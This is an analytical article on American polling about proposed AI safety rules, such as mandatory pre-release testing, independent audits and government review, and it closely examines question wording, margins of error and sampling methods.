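# Public support for specific AI regulatory measures

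## The measures and how polls measure support for them

Pollsters in the United States regularly ask whether the government should require companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to test their models before release, for example, open them to outside examiners, or pay for the harm they cause. These questions usually concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Congress has passed no general law on such models, so most of the questions are about rules that do not yet exist at the federal level. Universities and commercial pollsters run some of the polls, and groups that campaign for tighter rules pay for many of the others. Nearly all find more support than opposition for new safety rules. How much more depends on the measure, the wording and the answer choices, and the difference can exceed twenty points.

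### What the measures would require

Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or faults before the public can use it. Proposals differ on whether the developer or a government office runs the tests, and on whether a failed test stops the release. An audit is an examination of a model or company by someone outside the company, before or after release.

Licensing goes further, since a company may not build or release certain models until the government gives permission. A power to block is milder because companies can release models unless officials act to stop them. Some polls ask about licensing and others about a power to block, and the two are easy to confuse in a headline.

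A dedicated agency would be a permanent federal body that works mainly on AI. The closest existing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models. As of June 2026, CAISI existed only through executive action, so a president could close it without Congress's approval.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct causes. Under a negligence rule, the injured person must show that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, they need only show that the product caused the harm. Poll questions rarely distinguish between the two, although the difference would affect companies more than almost anything else in a liability bill.

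Incident reporting rules require a company to notify the government when a model does something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system. Disclosure rules require a company to reveal information it would otherwise keep private, usually safety test results and sometimes facts about training data. Whistleblower protections bar a company from firing, suing or otherwise punishing employees who report dangers.

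Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It can accompany a strict federal rule, a weak one or none, and a respondent's view may well depend on which of these is proposed. The best-known version is the moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states for ten years from regulating AI.

### Where federal policy stands

Federal policy in December 2026 consists mostly of voluntary arrangements. An executive order created a 30-day window in which companies may show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies before launch. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

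On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised robust internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had no enforcement mechanism.

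The agreement now has an overseer and deadlines. On October 4 Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). When it started work that month, the task force told the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 the White House published the deadlines. By December 31 each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White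 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would write existing federal programs into law and preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither has become law. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so the bills may change again.

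The six surveys that appear most often in the following sections all finished before the companies' September 29 agreement, the latest by two days. Any questions they asked about outside audits therefore concerned something the companies had not yet jointly promised. The main question now is whether the law should require companies to do what they promised.

### Four ways to ask

A plain item names a measure and asks whether people support or oppose it, without giving arguments. For example, the polling company Verasight asked about "requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing" in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The words "safety testing" suggest a benefit and the question mentions no drawbacks, so it is easy to say yes. A plain item therefore measures first reactions fairly well but probably overstates how much support would survive a public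 fight over the rule.

Pollsters can mention a drawback without writing out a whole argument. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86% support for independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", from a question asked in September 2026. This question falls somewhere between a plain and a balanced one.

A balanced item gives an argument for and an argument against a measure before asking whether respondents support it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation takes this furthest. Its respondents read a briefing and rate arguments on both sides before saying whether they support the measure, and experts from each side review the text beforehand. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the results. This method depends on the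 quality of the arguments, because a weak case against a measure inflates support for it. Respondents who have just read a briefing also know more than the general public, so their answers are closer to what voters might think after a debate than to current opinion.

In the Maryland ratings on rules for AI that makes decisions about people's lives, between 77% and 84% of respondents found the arguments for regulation convincing, and between 59% and 69% found the arguments against convincing. At least 36% must therefore have found an argument on each side convincing (77 plus 59, less 100). Some of them presumably saw merit in both, while others may have tended to agree with whatever argument they were given.

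That second possibility, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias, is a persistent problem with agree/disagree questions. Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster presents, especially when they have no settled view. Because the statements about AI nearly always favor regulation, the bias nearly always inflates measured support for it.

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two stated policies. Because both options are assertions, it removes the effect of people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. *AI Principles* (2026), a questionnaire with results from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, allows a rough comparison of the two formats. In the agree/disagree part, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and 4% disagreed. In a forced choice between a statement for human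 control and a rival statement that mandatory oversight slows progress, 77% chose the first and 11% chose the rival, nearly three times the share that had disagreed in the other format. The wording also differed, so the format does not explain the whole change.

The result of a forced-choice question depends heavily on the alternative, which the pollster picks. The AI Policy Institute, a research group whose polling makes the case for AI safety rules, paired an identically worded local ban on data centers with two different alternatives in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The ban got 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules and 38% when it was data centers with such rules, so neither figure measures absolute support for a ban.

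The answer options also tend to combine several measures. The Future of Life Institute's statement for human control called for an off-switch, a right to decide what to delegate, and honesty from builders about their products. A respondent who cared only about the off-switch could not choose it separately. The pro-regulation statement is Statement A in all six pairs in the published questionnaire. If respondents saw the statements in that order, anyone inclined to pick the first option added to its total.

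The AI Policy Institute tested eight framings of federal oversight on the same sample and found between 59% and 78% in favor. Support averaged about 68% across the five forced choices and about 65% across the three support-or-oppose items, a small gap. The framings also described different policies. The 59% was for national-security testing, while the 78% was for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation at all. The 19-point range therefore reflects real differences between the proposals as well as the effect of wording.

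### What a "not sure" option does to the numbers

Verasight asked about disclosure of test results and offered four answers, from strongly support to strongly oppose, with no "not sure" option. It found 89% in support and 11% opposed. In the same month, the AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory safety testing before release and included a "not sure" option. It found 71% in support, 13% opposed and 16% unsure. On these figures alone, disclosure appears 18 points more popular than testing.

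Most of that difference comes from counting unsure respondents in the second poll. Without them, 84 of every 100 respondents remain, 71 of them in favor, so the result becomes about 85% to 15%, within a few points of Verasight's. The rest of the difference could come from the measures, the populations (all adults in one poll, likely voters in the other) or chance.

Rescaling assumes that unsure respondents would split like everyone else if pressed, but they might not. Testing would still have a comfortable majority if they all opposed it (71% to 29%) or if they divided evenly (79% to 21%).

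Many of Verasight's respondents would probably have answered "not sure" about disclosure if the question had offered that option. On other questions in the same survey that had an option like that, between 33% and 56% chose it. The 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to judge whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more on the safety of a model. That question is harder than whether companies should publish test results, so the share who would have chosen "not sure" on disclosure was probably lower, though unlikely to be zero.

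Whether to count unsure respondents matters most when support is near a threshold. Here, a supermajority means at least two thirds of all respondents, including those who are unsure. The AI Policy Institute's item on national-security testing falls short, with 59% in support and 23% opposed. Excluding unsure respondents would raise support to 72%, above the threshold. Omitting a "not sure" option from a poll has the same effect, but readers can't see or undo the adjustment.

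### Margin of error and design effect

The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the true figure because the pollster interviewed a sample instead of everyone. At the usual 95% level the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( deff × p(1 − p) / n )

where *n* is the number of respondents, *p* is the share giving an answer, and *deff* is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling method increase the variance of the estimate. Pollsters normally report the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is largest.

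Weighting raises the variance because some people's answers count for more than others'. If a sample has too few young men, the pollster gives each one more weight, so the estimate depends more on those few men's answers. A common approximation of the design effect from weighting alone is n × Σw² / (Σw)², where *n* is the sample size and *w* is each respondent's weight. If half the sample has a weight of 0.5 and half has a weight of 1.5, the design effect is 1.25.

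*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives all the numbers needed for the formula. Its February and March survey had 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(1.68 × 0.25 / 1,330) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. Without the design effect, it would be 2.7 points. The survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

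The formula can also be used to calculate the design effect from a reported margin of error. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 people, which gives a design effect of (0.042 / 1.96)² × 1,007 / 0.25, or about 1.85. The poll is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 540 people. The Future of Life Institute reports 4.7 points for 1,004 people, which gives a design effect of about 2.3 and the precision of a simple random sample of about 435. Both pollsters gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which improves the answers but reduces precision.

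A poll can report a larger margin of error simply because it accounts more fully for its design effect. Quinnipiac and the Maryland program each interviewed 1,202 adults, but Quinnipiac reports a margin of 3.5 percentage points and Maryland 3.0. If both used the formula above, Quinnipiac allowed for a design effect of about 1.5 and Maryland for only about 1.1.

Results by party are less precise than results for the full sample. The AI Policy Institute's survey had about 339 Republicans. With the same design effect, the margin of error is about 7 points for that group and about 10 points for the gap between two groups of that size. A single poll of this kind is therefore weak evidence for or against small partisan differences.

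Changes over time also need careful interpretation. When Annenberg surveyed its panel again in June and July 2026, the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI had risen from 65% to 68%. The August edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a 95% interval for that change ranging from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have changed.

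### Why the formula does not cover opt-in panels

The margin of error measures how much a poll's result could vary by chance because of who was sampled, and it applies only if the pollster drew the sample at random. In a probability sample, such as Annenberg's panel, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for small rewards, and nobody knows how likely a given citizen was to end up in it.

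Suppose that few people join such panels, and that 75% of those who do favor a measure, compared with 65% of people of the same age, sex, race and education who never join. Polls of 1,000 and 100,000 panelists will both show support of about 75%, which is too high, though the larger poll will have a much smaller margin of error. More interviews reduce random error but not selection bias. Weighting removes that bias only to the extent that the weighting variables account for the differences between people who join and people who don't.

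People who fill in online surveys may well use AI more than their neighbors do, and the AI Policy Institute weights by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but not by AI use. This matters because heavy users view AI more favorably. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap on regulation was much narrower, with 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users saying government had done too little. A panel with too many heavy users would therefore make the public look somewhat more optimistic about AI than it is and would slightly understate the demand for rules.

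The AI Policy Institute cites a 2023 check in which YouGov put some of the institute's questions to its own respondents and got closely similar results. This supports the reliability of the institute's panel supplier, but it is weaker support for the method, because YouGov also uses an opt-in panel and any bias common to such panels would appear in both sets of results. Probability samples have a weakness too, since many of the people invited refuse to take part, but the pollster at least knows whom it invited.

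### The surveys that recur

Much of the evidence in the following sections comes from six polling programs. Quinnipiac's sample size and margin of error come from Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

| Sponsor | Dates | Sample and margin | Recruitment | Question forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, ±4.2 | Opt-in panels through the supplier Cint | Mostly forced choice; some support/oppose and agree/disagree; "not sure" offered |
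| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026 | 1,690 adults, ±2.8 | Mixed: random addresses, random text messages, online targeting | Plain items; no "not sure" on test disclosure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept. 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Random telephone numbers (the pollster's usual method) | Support/oppose with a cost named; choice among several options |
| Program for Public Consultation, University of Maryland | July 30–Aug. 7, 2025; earlier wave in March 2024 | 1,202 adults in 2025, ±3.0 | Opt-in panels in 2025 (Cint, Dynata, Prodege and others) | Balanced items after a briefing |
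| Future of Life Institute (*AI Principles*) | Feb. 19–20, 2026 | 1,004 likely voters, ±4.7 | Web panels | Forced choice between paired statements; agree/disagree; "not sure" offered |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–March 20 and June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,330 and 1,320 adults, ±3.5 each | Probability-based online panel | Choice among stated answers; the unsure stay in the percentages |

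The two Annenberg waves surveyed largely the same people, with 1,241 answering both times. Maryland's questions on testing and audits were about programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and health care, so they bear only indirectly on frontier models. Annenberg used the only probability-based panel in the table, but its questions were mostly about AI's effects and the general amount of regulation, so the detailed evidence for most of the specific measures comes from opt-in or mixed samples.

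## Mandatory safety testing before release

A law on pre-release testing could let a company test its own model and release it regardless of the result, or it could bar release until the model passes tests run by government examiners, which comes close to licensing. Most polls leave open who runs the tests, what the tests check for or what happens when a model fails, so two people who answer "support" may have quite different laws in mind.

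Pollsters most often leave out what happens if a model fails a test. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters six questions about testing or review without stating in any of them that a model that failed would have to stay off the market. Many respondents probably assumed it would, since a safety test that nobody has to pass sounds pointless. Anyone who cites the results as evidence of public support for a power to block releases is relying on that assumption.

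### The AI Policy Institute's six questions

The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Three of the questions were balanced items and three were forced choices.

The most popular proposal was a bill in Congress that would require companies to test their most powerful systems themselves before releasing them, partly to make sure that "bad actors" could not turn them into weapons. Respondents read that the bill would prevent large-scale harm and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology, but also that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control over AI development. They supported it by 71% to 13%.

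Respondents supported a formal safety review by 65% to 19%. The institute told them that White House officials were considering an executive order that could create one, but did not explain who would do the review or whether companies could decline. The question included opponents' warning that officials would get "too much control over which AI products reach the public". None of the other five questions came as close to mentioning a power to stop a release. The question was slightly out of date, because Trump had signed his order, which kept review voluntary, on June 2, eight days before the interviews began, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

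Government testing for national security risks got the lowest support, 59% to 23%. The institute described an existing arrangement in which federal experts worked with major companies to test, before release, whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The wording did not make this testing compulsory, so the 59% measures support for government testing itself, and respondents who wanted a legal requirement had no way to say so.

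The forced-choice questions measure support for compulsion more directly. In one, respondents chose between letting companies decide whether the government tests their models and requiring companies to submit them for government review before release. They preferred required review by 65% to 22%. This is probably the best measure of support for making review mandatory, because both options have the same reviewer and timing, and the institute presented no arguments with either. However, the question had no option for people who want no government review at all, so they had to pick the voluntary option or "not sure".

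The other two choices set government review against a lighter approach. Respondents preferred government review by 69% to 19% over avoiding new review requirements and helping American companies develop AI quickly. They also preferred a formal review process, which the institute compared to the review of new drugs, over "light-touch oversight" by 68% to 20%. Under light-touch oversight, the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and step in mainly after problems occurred. A drugmaker can't sell a new drug until regulators approve it, but the formal review option mentioned only a review before wide release. It is unclear how many respondents assumed that regulators could also block the release of an AI model.

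| Proposal | In favor | Opposed, or chose the alternative | Not sure | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Independents in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill requiring companies to test | 71% | 13% | 16% | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| Formal safety review | 65% | 19% | 15% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Government national-security testing | 59% | 23% | 18% | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| Required review (alternative: voluntary review) | 65% | 22% | 14% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
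| More active government review (alternative: focus on AI opportunity) | 69% | 19% | 12% | 74% | 62% | 70% |
| Drug-style review (alternative: light-touch oversight) | 68% | 20% | 12% | 76% | 64% | 63% |

Company-run testing got 71% support as a legal duty but only 20% as a substitute for government review. Voters seem willing to let companies do the testing as long as the law requires it. None of the six questions included testing by independent experts, the group Americans trust most to regulate AI according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

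The table also shows that answers to a forced choice can easily be mistaken for plain support. The Star-Telegram reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans "would support" the formal review process, but those are the shares who preferred it to light-touch oversight. When the institute asked only about support for a formal review, the figure was 12 points lower among Democrats (64%) and nearly the same among Republicans (66%).

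### The gap between 59% and 71%

Support for the bill requiring companies to test was 12 points higher than support for government national-security testing, and support for the formal review was halfway between the two. Chance can't explain the full 12-point gap. The same people answered both questions, so the margin of error on the difference depends on how many gave different answers. Even if that number were as high as the totals allow, the margin would be about 7 points, using the design effect of 1.85 implied by the institute's reported margin. The 6-point gaps between the formal review and each of the other two measures are less certain, because the institute's tables do not show how many people changed their answers between questions.

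The share of unsure respondents also explains little of the difference in support, since it was 18% on national-security testing and 16% on the bill. Opposition fell from 23% to 13%, so on balance people moved from opposing to supporting.

One possible explanation is who does the testing. Critics of all three proposals objected to government control, but that objection is weaker against the bill, which has companies rather than government experts test the models. This would fit voters who want testing but are wary of officials doing it, though 65% chose compulsory government review in the forced-choice questions, which suggests that any such wariness is limited.

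The threats mentioned in the wording probably matter less. The question on the bill mentioned weaponization and foreign adversaries, but the question on national-security testing mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks, which are at least as alarming.

Another possibility is that many Democrats were reacting to the Trump administration. Support for the bill was higher than support for national-security testing by 16 points among Democrats, 13 among independents and only 7 among Republicans. The question on national-security testing described work that the current federal government was doing, and in the published questionnaire it comes straight after one asking for an opinion of Donald Trump. The 91% of Democrats who had just rated him unfavorably may have been reluctant to give his officials more influence over technology companies, whereas the bill came from Congress. But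 64% of Democrats supported the formal review, which the institute attributed to the White House, so distrust of Trump can't fully explain the results.

The order of the questions could also have raised support for the bill. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had already been asked whether they agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can control them, and that the most powerful systems need an off switch. They had also been asked twice about a ban on more powerful AI. A bill requiring safety tests may have seemed modest by comparison. The questions on national-security testing and the formal review were the first two about AI in the survey, so respondents answered them before seeing any of these other questions.

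Only random assignment could separate these explanations. Suppose the institute had shown a random half of its sample a bill under which companies run the tests, and the other half an identical bill under which government experts run them. Any difference beyond chance would then come from that one change. The AI Policy Institute reports that it used split-sample experiments for several topics, but its tables show 1,006 or 1,007 answers to each of the six questions here, so practically everyone answered all of them. The three proposals also differ in tester, legal status, arguments and place in the questionnaire. Even a proper experiment on this sample could have detected only a fairly large effect, because with about 500 people in each half and the same design effect, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 8 points.

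### Tests for AI that makes decisions about people

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found even higher support for a stricter rule covering a different kind of AI, programs that make decisions affecting people's lives, such as whom to hire. In its July and August 2025 survey, 79% favored requiring these programs to pass a government test before use. The test would check whether a program might break regulations, make biased decisions or have security weaknesses.

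Here, respondents at least knew that the program had to pass the test, but these programs are not frontier models. Software that ranks job applicants may be quite simple, and testing whether it treats women and men alike would not show whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a pathogen. The two tests require different skills, and many people have already encountered unequal treatment in hiring or can easily picture it.

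News coverage can omit this distinction. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, which appears to describe a later survey by the same program, refers to a government-designed test "to ensure that AI models are safe". Readers would reasonably assume that this includes the models behind popular chatbots.

Support for mandatory safety testing has hardly changed. It was 81% in March 2024, 79% in 2025 and 78% in February 2026, when the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 2,509 adults and 22% were opposed. A three-point drop is about what chance could produce. The comparison is not exact, however, because respondents in 2025 rated arguments for and against the proposal before deciding, while the published part of the 2026 questionnaire has only a short introduction that mentions regulations, data security and unintended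 bias, followed by a choice between "favor" and "oppose".

The two formats gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the arguments had little net effect on opinion, even though majorities in 2025 had found the case against regulation convincing. But opinion may have shifted between the surveys, and the change of format may have hidden the shift. Almost everyone in 2026 picked a side, so the 78% should be compared with the institute's results excluding unsure respondents. On that basis, its bill on frontier models had about 85% support.

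Republicans and Democrats support mandatory government testing at similar rates, which is unusual for a regulatory proposal. In 2025, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favored it, yet support was 74% in the most Republican states and 85% in the most Democratic ones. By February 2026, support was 78% among Republicans, 82% among Democrats and 67% among independents. In a separate sample of 600 Ohio adults interviewed in May and June 2026, 76% were in favor. The nonprofit Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that two thirds of both Democrats and Republicans supported the program's AI proposals in nearly all the competitive states and districts surveyed.

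### Polls by other sponsors

In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 76% of adults said companies should have to prove an AI system safe before its public release, 12% said they should not, and 12% were unsure. Among the 1,700 registered voters in the sample, 79% said yes and 10% said no. Demand Progress is a progressive advocacy group. The polling firm Bullfinch Group ran the survey online from September 6 to 11, 2025.

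Proving that a model is safe is much harder than testing it. A company could run every test it knows and still be unable to show that a model will never do serious harm, so a strict reading of the requirement would keep most frontier models off the market. Few respondents can have meant that. They more likely took the question to mean that a seller should make sure a product is safe before releasing it. The question also mentioned no drawbacks. When respondents in the same survey were told that more government oversight would mean slower AI progress, 54% supported the oversight.

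In the published questionnaire, the only question before this one was whether AI could soon be "used in ways that are dangerous", with weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Respondents who have just considered these dangers will find it harder to oppose requiring proof of safety. The stated margin of error, 2.19 points for 2,000 people, equals the formula's result with a design effect of 1, so it doesn't account for weighting.

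In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% of Republican voters said the law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted neither. Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters between May 8 and 10, 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points. The poll has no figures for Democrats, independents or voters as a whole.

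The nonprofit that sponsored this poll of Republicans campaigns for AI safeguards and was lobbying the Republican president at the time. Rocco reports in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* that the group wrote to the White House in the week it released the poll, recommending mandatory testing of frontier models for cyberattack and weapons risks.

The AI Policy Institute's figures still support the main result. In the institute's poll a month later, 62% of Republicans chose required review, 24% chose voluntary review and 14% were unsure. Morning Consult offered no separate "unsure" option on this question, and without the unsure respondents, the institute's figure for required review rises to 72%. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the polls named different reviewers (independent testers in one, the government in the other) and offered different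 numbers of options.

Another question in the May poll was worded more favorably. Respondents learned that President Trump was considering a plan to let the government test advanced systems for national security risks before release, and 76% supported it, while 12% opposed it. Only 65% of Republicans supported the AI Policy Institute's version, which didn't mention Trump and included critics' objections. Trump's name and the lack of a counterargument probably both contributed to the difference, but the two polls can't show how much each contributed.

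The results on drug-style review need more caution. Half of the Republicans picked a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% picked a rule that the government must approve systems as safe before release, and 9% picked neither. The first two figures do not establish 91% support for government review, because the question had no option for voluntary testing or lighter oversight. The two main answers also overlap, since drug review requires approval before sale. On the poll's one clear question about the consequences of a bad result, 81% would let the government delay a system that national security experts judged a serious cyber or biological threat.

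The highest figures for public support of frontier AI testing come from an October 2026 poll in two states. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that 85% of likely voters in Iowa and 87% in Ohio backed government safety testing before deployment. Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, interviewed 501 people in Iowa and 504 in Ohio from October 19 to 22, with a margin of error of 4.4 points in each state. Its memo does not identify who paid for the poll.

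All ten proposals in that poll, from parental controls to a ban on chatbot relationships with minors, won at least 73% support in both states, so part of the support for each one reflects a general wish for safer AI. Republicans in the same poll were much less united when they had to choose between safety measures and fewer regulations, preferring safety measures by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. The 87% in Ohio is 11 points above the Maryland program's figure for the same state, though that program asked all adults about automated decisions.

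Inquire's poll is apparently the latest to ask about testing before release. No pollster seems to have asked a national sample about it since the companies signed their voluntary commitments on September 29, so it is unknown whether those commitments have led the public to see less need for a legal requirement.

### Where support is weakest

Support is lowest among young adults. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey (2026), 46% of the 215 respondents under 35 supported the bill requiring companies to test, and 32% opposed it. For the formal review, 44% were in favor and 35% were opposed. Assuming the same design effect as the full sample, the margin of error on a lead in this group is about 16 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. Half of the group preferred required review and 28% preferred voluntary review, a lead that exceeds the margin of error.

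Among voters aged 65 and over, 83% supported the bill and 4% opposed it. The 37-point difference in support between the youngest and oldest groups is far larger than any party difference on testing in the survey. Democrats and Republicans supported this bill at the same rate.

Age also complicates the explanations for the gap in support between the bill and national-security testing. Among respondents under 35, support was slightly lower for the bill than for national-security testing (46% compared with 51%), but among those 65 and over it was 19 points higher. If the bill's content or the alarming questions before it raised support, the effect was not visible among younger respondents.

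Most of the age difference in support for the bill looks like a real difference of opinion, not a result of careless answering. People who click at random push every result toward an even split, but only 9% of the young respondents disagreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. If random clickers spread themselves evenly over the three answers, they made up at most about 27% of the group. Removing that many would leave roughly 51% of young respondents in favor of the bill and 32% against, still far below its support among older people. Young people in this survey were less worried about AI than older people, and many of them may see a testing law as a restriction on something they use.

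Among people who voted for neither Trump nor Harris in 2024, most of them presumably non-voters, 43% supported national-security testing, 28% opposed it and 29% were unsure. That was the lowest support from any group on any of the six questions. On the bill, 13% were opposed, the same share as among everyone else, and 32% were unsure. A campaign on either side could reach the undecided people in this group.

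The bill also had more support among college graduates (80%) than among everyone else (66%). Among the 185 Black respondents, 50% supported the formal review and 32% opposed it, although the margin of error for a group that small is about 10 points. No group in the published breakdowns had more opponents than supporters on any of the six questions.

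## Independent audits and who should judge safety

A testing law must also specify whether the company, a private outside auditor or government experts will test the model. The company knows its model best, but developers who test their own models also decide what counts as passing, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). An outside auditor solves that problem as long as the company can't hire a lenient one. Government examiners don't depend on the company for their pay, though some voters worry about giving officials that much influence over private firms.

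Polls often don't distinguish between review by government and review by independent evaluators. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes "strong bipartisan support for government-led regulation", although one of the rules in the survey would have independent evaluators, not officials, review the models.

### Support for each arrangement

In Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, 72% of respondents said independent experts should run safety tests before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. On who should write the rules, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together and only 16% would let each company write its own. Respondents were thus more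 than twice as willing to let a company test itself as to let it write its own rules.

The testing figures add up to 157%, so many respondents chose more than one tester. At least 20% must have chosen both experts and the government (72 + 48 − 100). The 52% who did not choose the government did not necessarily oppose government testing, and some may have thought experts would do it better. Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults for the same project in June 2026, but the summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) mainly covers AI use, trust and training and has no new figure on who should test.

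Verasight found more support for outside review than Gallup did. In June 2026, 89% of its respondents favored requiring companies to have their most powerful systems reviewed by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", including 53% who strongly favored it, while 11% opposed it. Support was 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans. Part of the difference from Gallup's 72% is that Verasight's respondents judged one rule on its own, so someone who would rather have the government do the testing could still support it.

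The 89% is also probably too high, because it comes from a plain question with no "not sure" option. If a quarter of respondents had chosen "not sure" and the rest had split the same way, support would have been about two thirds. A supermajority probably supports outside review, but this poll alone isn't enough to establish that.

A voluntary version did less well, even in a poll by the group that promotes it. Fathom, a nonprofit, proposes that the government authorize private organizations to check AI systems and that companies decide whether to seek verification. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea and 17% had a negative one. A positive impression is a weaker commitment than support for a law, and it doesn't show that people prefer the voluntary approach. The AI Policy Institute's respondents clearly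 preferred required government review to voluntary review.

In a 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 78% favored letting the government audit decision-making programs already in use, such as those for hiring or lending, and require companies to fix any problems. Support was 77% in March 2024. It was slightly higher among Republicans (82%) than Democrats (78%), but lower in the most Republican states (72%) than in the most Democratic ones (83%).

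Support for these audits was almost the same as for a government test before use (79%), although later audits can catch problems that such a test would miss. For example, a hiring program might pass a test on sample applications and then treat real applicants unfairly. The proposal would allow audits but not require them, so an agency with few staff might audit hardly any companies. It also combined the audit with a duty to fix problems, and some respondents may have cared mainly about that duty.

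### Who sets the standards and who has the final say

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether AI companies or the federal government should develop safety standards and judge the companies' compliance. Most (62%) chose the government, while 24% chose the companies and 14% were unsure. Among Democrats, 67% chose the government, as did 61% of Republicans and 57% of independents.

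Both options combined writing the standards with checking whether companies meet them. Respondents who wanted government standards and private auditors, roughly the American system for company accounts, could not choose that combination. Most of them presumably chose the government, so the 62% includes some who would rather have outside experts do the checking.

In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 61% of registered voters wanted some part of government to oversee AI, almost the same share as in the AI Policy Institute's poll. State governments were chosen by 26%, Congress by 24% and the president by 11%, while 28% chose the tech industry and about one in ten wanted no regulation. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, concluded that voters were divided, but most chose some part of government and differed over which one. The industry came first only because Fox divided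 the government into three options, and its lead over the states and Congress was too small to rule out chance. The poll interviewed 1,001 voters drawn from a national voter file and had a margin of error of 3 points.

Fox stopped making voters choose between bodies in May 2026 and let them rate each one separately. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the same of the federal government, and 39% said so of state governments. Neither Fox question offered independent experts as an option.

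Longer lists of options split opinion further. Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates large companies, surveyed 1,000 adults online in August 2026. In its write-up, *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, the top choice was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration (23%), followed by an industry coalition (18%) and an international board of industry experts (13%), while 20% were unsure. The write-up attributes the 23% to daily AI users, but it must be the figure for all adults, since 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition.

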